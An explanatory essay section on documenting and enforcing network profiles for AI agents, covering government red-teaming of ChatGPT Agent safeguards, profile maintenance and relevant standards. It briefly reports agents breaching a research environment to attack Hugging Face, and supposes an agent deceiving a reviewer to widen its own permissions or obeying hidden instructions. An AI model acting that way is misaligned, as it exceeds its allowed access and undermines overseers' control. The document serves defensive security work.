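The UK's AI Security Institute tested safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August 2025, its staff met OpenAI's about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By testing the whole product, they found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI had given them unreleased prototypes and access to the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and had turned off the system that bans abusive accounts. These advantages helped the testers find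 weaknesses faster, but real attackers wouldn't have them, so a successful attack by the institute didn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, does confirm that the testing led to concrete security improvements. But assurance covers only the system tested. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from research containers, a different environment from the product CAISI had examined. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI now also uses models to search its own systems for attack paths, including unintended connections.

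The bug-fixing company is unlikely to get help from a government institute, but it can hire a security firm. It should give the testers the profile, the diagram and the assurance argument, and ask them to disprove the main claim in any way they can. Telling them to attack only the proxy would leave the other sub-claims untested.

### Keeping the profile up to date

All this evidence describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. The company should keep the profile in version control beside the agent's code, so that anyone who adds a tool can update the profile in the same change. It should not keep the profile in the repository that the agent repairs, because the agent could then propose changes to its own permissions and would need to deceive only one hurried reviewer to get them approved. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges,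 and storing the profile separately is an easy way to do that here.

A new tool, a new kind of task or a new model should each trigger a review. A change of model is the easiest to overlook because it may not alter the list of hosts. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of controls for AI systems that make predictions, warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and recommends scanning for vulnerabilities again after significant changes. An agent is probably at least as sensitive to such changes. A new model might use a permitted host in ways the old one never did, so the company should rerun the tests and watch the first runs closely.

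Some of this can be automated. Leath and Huang's scanner can block a code change that introduces a threat above a chosen severity, and they plan for it to alert when someone registers a new tool without a matching threat analysis. They are promoting their own product, however, and give no figures for their claim that developers become more careful. The simpler rule suggested earlier, that any change adding a tool must also update the inventory, would catch many of the same omissions. It wouldn't detect a supplier moving its service to a new host, so the company also needs a scheduled review.

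Exceptions need an end date because people rarely complain about a permission that is too wide. If a developer needs the agent to use the JavaScript registry for two weeks, the entry should contain the reason, the developer's name and an expiry date, and software should remove the entry on that date. A developer who still needs access can ask again in a minute. An outdated entry can become dangerous even if the company changes nothing, for instance if a supplier closes down and an attacker registers its old domain.

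Requests made during a run also need a default. A sample configuration from GenSecAI, an open-source project, requires approval for network requests outside the allowlist and refuses them if nobody answers within 300 seconds. Refusing is safer because most such requests will arrive when nobody is watching.

Each entry in the inventory already has an owner, but the profile as a whole needs one too. The profile's owner decides disputed exceptions, receives the test results and can stop the agent. When the owner leaves the company, the handover should include naming a successor. The owner can also widen the profile as evidence accumulates. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their assurance measures mature.

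### What standards, guidance and law require

Many documents recommend giving agents the least privilege they need, but fewer recommend writing down what an agent should communicate with. An administrator can follow the least-privilege advice by removing permissions that look excessive, without recording which ones the agent needs.

According to TechInformed's summary of NIST's guidance, zero trust is an approach to security in which a system is not implicitly trusted because of its network location or owner. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) also recommends that organisations survey their assets, users, data flows and workflows before adopting the approach. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) also puts data flow mapping in the opening phase, alongside inventories of users, devices and applications. The only data flow mapping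 task in this phase is to start defining detailed access rules. This early mapping is the closest official guidance comes to treating expected traffic as groundwork. However, the map covers an organisation's whole network, and the NSA describes its phases as a way to organise the work, not as doctrine.

The most specific requirements are in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. One enhancement to its boundary-protection control, SC-7, requires organisations to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. Another requires them to document the business need for each exception to their traffic policy and how long it will last, and to remove exceptions that are no longer needed. For exchanges of information with other systems, including cloud and web services, a separate control, CA-3, requires agreements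 that document the interfaces, the security requirements and the sensitivity of the information. These requirements cover most fields of a network profile, although NIST wrote none of them for agents. Open Security Architecture, which publishes design patterns, already applies SC-7 to agents, with a network allowlist for the containers they run in.

NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems, but NIST had posted neither as of 20 October 2026. (The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".) In its January outline, NIST put the agent volume last in the series, which it expected to finish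 in 2027 if resources allowed.

That outline covers predictive AI, but it gives some idea of what to expect. It assumes that organisations already use SP 800-53's controls for moderate-impact systems, which include denying traffic by default, and adds threat modelling and exfiltration prevention to that set. However, its exfiltration tests cover attackers who extract training data through a model's answers, rather than agents that upload files.

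OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for its list of the ten most critical risks in agentic applications. For tool misuse, it recommends an egress allowlist for each tool, along with limits on the tool's permissions and rate of use. Such an allowlist is close to a network profile, but having one for each tool works poorly for a command line. The bug-fixing agent's command line runs Git, the package installer and the tests, so its allowlist would have to include every host that any of them needs.

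Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies has an appendix of cyber security prerequisites for agents. The appendix covers authentication, sandboxing, expiring credentials, least privilege and threat modelling, but it does not include a list of expected communications. Under the two closest entries, entitlements should cover only the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and owners should understand the possible external effects of every component. Elsewhere the agencies recommend an allowlist of approved tools and suggest human approval for network egress, which they group with system resets and the deletion of critical records. An organisation could follow all of this and still have no written list of the destinations it expects an agent to contact. The UK agency's later interim guidance is more explicit about the networks and services an agent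 can reach.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article names attacks such as poisoned training data and deceptive inputs but doesn't mention network destinations. The Act's rules on technical documentation are more relevant, because they require a description of how a high-risk system interacts with outside hardware and software. AgenticRail's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, a vendor's page, gives December 2027 as the start of enforcement for high-risk systems. A bug-fixing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

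| Text | Status | Does it ask for a list of expected communications? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's zero-trust architecture | Guidance | It recommends a survey of the organisation's data flows |
| NSA's discovery phase | Guidance for US defence and national security systems | It includes a map of data flows, but not one for each agent |
| SP 800-53 (SC-7 and CA-3) | Mandatory for US federal agencies | In effect, through documented exceptions and agreements |
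| NIST's overlays for agents | Not yet published | Not yet known |
| OWASP's list for agents | Voluntary | Yes, as an allowlist for each tool |
| Australian Signals Directorate's guidance | Guidance | No, but it asks for least privilege and an allowlist of tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | No |

### Whether the profile has to come first

Companies that sell identity software tend to argue that security starts with identity. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* calls a unique, verifiable identity the anchor for every access decision, and cites an open-source framework to support registering agents before they operate. Okta has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument is sound. A list of destinations would not have helped OpenAI distinguish the agents that shared a credential. A company can also issue identities before it knows what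 its agents will contact, and a network profile has to name the agent it covers.

Identity checks can't replace the network profile, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction still has a valid identity and sends requests with the right credentials. Microsoft (2026) recommends restricting access by resource, data and operation, to make "the where and what of access as explicit as the who".

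A team could also start by refusing all traffic. This needs no list and takes a few minutes, so it is a sensible first step for any new agent. But an agent with no permitted traffic can't contact its model, so the team soon has to decide what to allow. LoginRadius' *How to Enforce Outbound HTTP Allowlists for AI Agents* presents default-deny as an alternative to opening the network and monitoring it later, but its approach also includes defining the permitted domains for each agent. The team could add a host each time something fails, but the resulting list would only record what the agent had tried to contact, without a reason for each entry.

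The case for starting with observation is strongest when an agent is already in use, because there may be nobody who knows everything it contacts, and blocking unfamiliar traffic at once could stop important work. Help Net Security's *The NSA lays out the first steps for zero trust adoption* describes the discovery phase as a way to understand the current environment before planning later phases. However, a reviewer needs a rough statement of the agent's purpose to judge the recorded traffic, so observation is mostly a way of writing a profile. The agent also remains exposed during observation.

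A company can take useful steps before anyone has written a network profile, such as issuing identities, isolating the machine, shortening the life of credentials and recording traffic. The profile is a prerequisite for some later steps, however. Without a statement of what the agent needs, the company can't define "unapproved party", choose an undeclared address for its tests or decide whether an exception is justified.

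That statement doesn't have to be a separate document. For an agent with six permitted hosts, comments in the policy file may be enough if someone other than the policy's author checks them against the agent's purpose. A practical way to set up a new agent would be to first give it an identity and an isolated container with all traffic refused, then write a one-page draft of what it should contact, and then run the agent on test data while a proxy records what the draft would block. The owner can then correct the draft, turn on enforcement and run the refusal tests before the agent receives real source code.
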